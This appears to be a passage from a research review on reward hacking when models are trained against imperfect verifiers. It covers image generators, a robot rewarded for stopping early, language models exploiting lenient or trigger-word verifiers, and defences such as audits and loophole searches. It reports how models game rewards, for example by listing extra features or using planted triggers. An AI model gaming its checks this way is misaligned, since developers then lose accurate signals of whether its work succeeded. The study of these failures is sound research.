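The check raised realism in all eight comparisons. It usually made the pictures match their prompts slightly better too, but it lowered the aesthetic grade wherever HPS was part of the reward. In the small model trained with HPS, adding the check lowered the aesthetic grade from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because it discouraged the saturated colors.

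The clearest case of reward hacking is the large model trained on HPS alone. Its aesthetic grade rose from 0.55 to 0.65 while its realism grade fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The small model is weaker evidence of reward hacking because every reward made its pictures more realistic. Its artifacts look more like flaws that the rewards failed to correct than damage from training. An AI model graded all of these results, and it may miss some of the same flaws as the VLM that supplied the reward.

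### A robot that never finishes the job

A program can often check whether a robot has completed its task, so the gap between reward and success is easy to measure. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a task called Assemble-Nut. A frozen VLM judged from video whether each attempt had succeeded. The VLM's reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of the five runs.

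The VLM often marked the task as successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. A partly finished task looks much like a finished one, and picking up the nut is easier than assembling it. The VLM therefore rewarded the robot for stopping early.

The remedy again changed the instructions rather than the VLM. The researchers took three successful demonstrations of each task and cut them into clips that ended at different moments, most of them before the task was complete. A second VLM saw examples of the verifier's mistakes and proposed new instructions. The method kept a proposal if it improved

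$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the verifier rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight means that avoiding false positives comes first. In another task, putting a can in its place, the original instructions accepted all of the finished clips and 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.749. The revised instructions accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007. Instructions that made the VLM reject everything would have scored 1.000, only slightly less, so the researchers repeated the search from several starting points to avoid that result.

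These rates come from the same demonstrations the method used for tuning. But the robots also learned better with the new instructions, and their success rates in simulation were up to 40% higher. For a physical robot putting a lid on a pot, the success rate was 20% higher after about 100 attempts, roughly as good as with a hand-written success check. Losing almost a third of the true successes did less harm than rewarding unfinished work.

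### Is a noisy verifier good enough?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much verifier errors matter in reinforcement learning. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies, mostly of language models trained on math and code, and concluded that many of the conflicting results concern different kinds of error.

A random error is unrelated to anything in the output except whether it is correct. If the verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong outputs and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the average reward for a correct output exceeds that for a wrong one by

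$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones has $J = 1 - 0.30 - 0.05 = 0.65$. In theory, random errors multiply the speed of learning by $J$, and training goes in the wrong direction only if $J$ is negative. When both error rates equal $r$, $J$ is $1-2r$, the same factor as for randomly reversed preference pairs.

The evidence that training can tolerate verifier errors comes mainly from math and code, and includes Plesner and colleagues' *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*. Gupta and Joshi report that their coding models scored within 2 points of the clean-reward result when rewards were flipped for up to 15% of answer groups. In a math study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a standard test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips.

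Even random errors sometimes hurt training. In the same math study, a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong. In the coding study, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than flipping whole groups did.

A verifier's systematic errors depend on something in the output, so a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. A different trigger left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because the model gained too little by using it. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage depended on how much the trigger improved the reward and how often the model produced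 it before training.

A frozen VLM makes systematic errors. If it mistakes written digits for the position of a clock's hands, it will probably keep doing so throughout training, and the generator may be able to exploit this error for every clock. The studies of random noise therefore give little reassurance about using a VLM as the reward.

Not every systematic error spreads, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied natural errors in the tests for MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks. The original tests accept certain wrong programs every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks with either these tests or a much larger set, using five runs of 400 steps each. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points, and the difference was likely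 below 0.75 points according to the preregistered analysis.

About half of the rewarded errors that Zhang examined were wrong programs, and the rest were due to faults in the stricter tests. The share of rewarded errors didn't grow during training. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the model had written similar ones before training. Each weak test accepted a different kind of wrong program, which may be why no single trick became dominant. The models were small and the runs were short, so larger models might still find a more general trick.

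### Errors that change the ranking

Researchers usually can't measure exactly how far a verifier's score is from the truth, because nobody knows the true score of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a text task where a program can calculate the true score. A language model has to explain why an access policy, a set of rules about what software may do, allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and there are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for the program to work out which features decided the outcome of each one. A good explanation names those features and no others.

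The researchers weakened the exact verifier in several ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. Before training, they measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. This is close to the preference reversal rate of a set of pairs. Some versions have two training runs:

| Verifier | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
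|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.73 |
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| One policy rule missing | 2–4% | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Some similar features merged | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Language model identifies the features | 9% | 0.87 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 4% | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 31% | 0.64 |
| No penalty for extra features, version 1 | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
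| No penalty for extra features, version 2 | 13% | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

The two versions without a penalty for extra features were too lenient, and the model exploited both. It named more and more features, because a long list was likely to include the right ones. In one run of version 1, the verifier's score reached 0.94 on new requests while the true score fell to 0.67.

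Verifiers that mostly ranked outputs correctly did little or no harm, even when their scores were wrong. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores more than 0.3 too low by the end, but training still worked. The training method compares several explanations of the same request, so an error cancels out if it shifts all their scores equally, as it does in a preference pair. Agreement bias is therefore harmful only when it favors the worse output.

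The language-model verifier was among the harmless ones. It ended level with the exact verifier, but in a single run, and the researchers measured its ranking errors in a separate test. It also only had to identify which features an explanation named.

Random verifier errors on 15% of features left the model about as badly off as the lenient verifiers did. This is much more noise than 15% of rewards being wrong, because with ten features, the verifier misjudges at least one in about 80% of explanations. But the noisy verifier's own scores were also low, ending at 0.52 and 0.35 in the two runs, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas a lenient verifier gives high scores even when the model has failed in the same way.

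The verifier that checked only the decision caused another problem. The model almost always got the decision right, so all of its explanations received the same reward, which left it with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

In ten further runs with different software and models, version 1 of the lenient verifier always did some harm, and the harm was statistically clear in seven. But the loss compared with exact training was smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

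### Do mixed rewards help?

Adding a second reward helps only if it detects a fault that the first one misses. HPS and Grounding DINO measure different qualities, and training on both gave steadier results than training on either alone. But neither can reliably distinguish a clean picture from a flawed one, so the flaws stayed. Combining a checklist with PickScore worked fairly well in the experiments by Ban and colleagues, but it has a similar gap if the checklist includes no questions about distorted bodies or objects.

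The artifact check fills that gap for now. It is still a learned verifier, and it preferred the flawed picture in 39 of the 202 pairs. A generator trained against it for long enough might learn to produce the kinds of flaw it misses, so developers should look at new pictures from time to time even when the artifact score is high.

Adding more verifiers of the same kind helps little. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading language models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

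### Correcting the reward with audits

Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect wrongly accepted outputs from the training record alone. If the verifier gives each output the same verdict in two cases, the outputs, rewards and updates will be identical, even if every accepted output is correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. Analyzing the record can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check outputs by another method.

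Their correction uses such checks, which they call audits, during training. If $g$ is the update that the verifier's reward calls for, the corrected update is

$$g - \lambda\,P_\perp \nabla p_A$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of the wrong outputs that the audits have found, and $\nabla p_A$ is the direction that would make them more likely, so subtracting it makes them less likely. The projection $P_\perp$ removes any part of the correction that would change how fast accepted outputs grow, and $\lambda$ sets the correction's strength. As long as accepted outputs keep growing at the same rate, fewer wrong outputs among them means more correct ones.

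On the digit task, this raised correctness on test prompts from 2.2% to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. A sample was enough because the audits were perfectly accurate and the accepted errors were all of one kind. A picture generator makes many kinds of error, so a small audit could miss the rare ones. With preference pairs, a developer can get some of the same benefit more simply by auditing each round's chosen outputs and removing the bad ones before training.

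Occasional exact checks may not be enough once a model has found a strong trick. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, using an exact verifier at every tenth step turned some permanent stalls into delays. Preventing a collapse required an exact verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick.

### Looking for loopholes before training

A developer can also look for flaws in the verifier before the generator exploits them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated many kinds of wrong answers and recorded which ones a verifier accepted but a stricter version rejected. The verifiers, which Ray had deliberately given bugs, accepted 83% of the wrong math answers, 87% of the wrong structured commands to software tools, and 56% of the wrong short programs.

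Ray fixed the bugs one at a time to see which repairs mattered. For math, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false positives from 83% to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers removed the rest. To show how the bugs would have affected training, Ray ran a simple search against the buggy math verifier. The search reached an average reward of 0.97, but the stricter verifier accepted only 15% of its answers. Ray didn't train a language model, and the stricter verifiers could still have other loopholes even though they produced no false positives on the test cases.

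An audit can also use the generator's ordinary outputs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but not the overall harm, which was close to zero.

The test by Arunkumar and colleagues is the easiest to adapt to preference pairs, because it measures how often the verifier ranks two outputs in the wrong order. For a checklist, a developer could collect pairs of pictures in which one meets a condition and the other only seems to, such as a clock whose hands show the right time and a clock with the right time written on it in digits. If the verifier often picks the picture that only seems to meet the condition, the checklist question needs rewording before training begins.

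Testing the verifier once at the start isn't enough, because the generator's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. They also report that researchers trained a language-model judge on the tricks that had fooled it. This prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a fresh search found new tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time. Researchers can keep the verifier frozen within each round of training and give it new questions or replace it between rounds.

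Evidence on all of these defenses is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### Checks that need no judgment

The surest way to remove a learned verifier's errors is to replace it with an exact calculation. Sabour and colleagues did this for some visual properties. To get a symmetric picture, they used the reward

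$$r(x) = -d\big(x, T(x)\big)$$

where $T(x)$ is the mirror image of picture $x$ and $d$ measures the difference between the two. No trick can make an asymmetric picture score zero. But a completely black picture does score zero, so an exact check can still be incomplete, and the prompt's other conditions need checks of their own.

Few conditions in ordinary prompts can be checked by a calculation on pixels. Exact checks are more practical when a program creates the task. For example, a program can draw a scene with three red cubes, record the number of cubes, and use that record to check a VLM's description. An image generator's pictures don't come with such a record, except in tasks with one right solution, such as the mazes that Liu, Zhang and colleagues used.

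Training on artificial tasks is useful only if the improvement carries over to natural ones, and the text experiment had mixed results. Arunkumar and colleagues trained models with the exact verifier on artificial policies and tested them on real ones. These models scored 0.740 and 0.745, compared with 0.728 for the base model, a difference small enough to be chance. A model that had learned to exploit the lenient verifier scored highest, at 0.779, because it named nearly every feature and the scoring formula happened to favor long lists on these policies. The researchers saw the problem only when they looked at precision, the share of named features that mattered, where that model tied for last.
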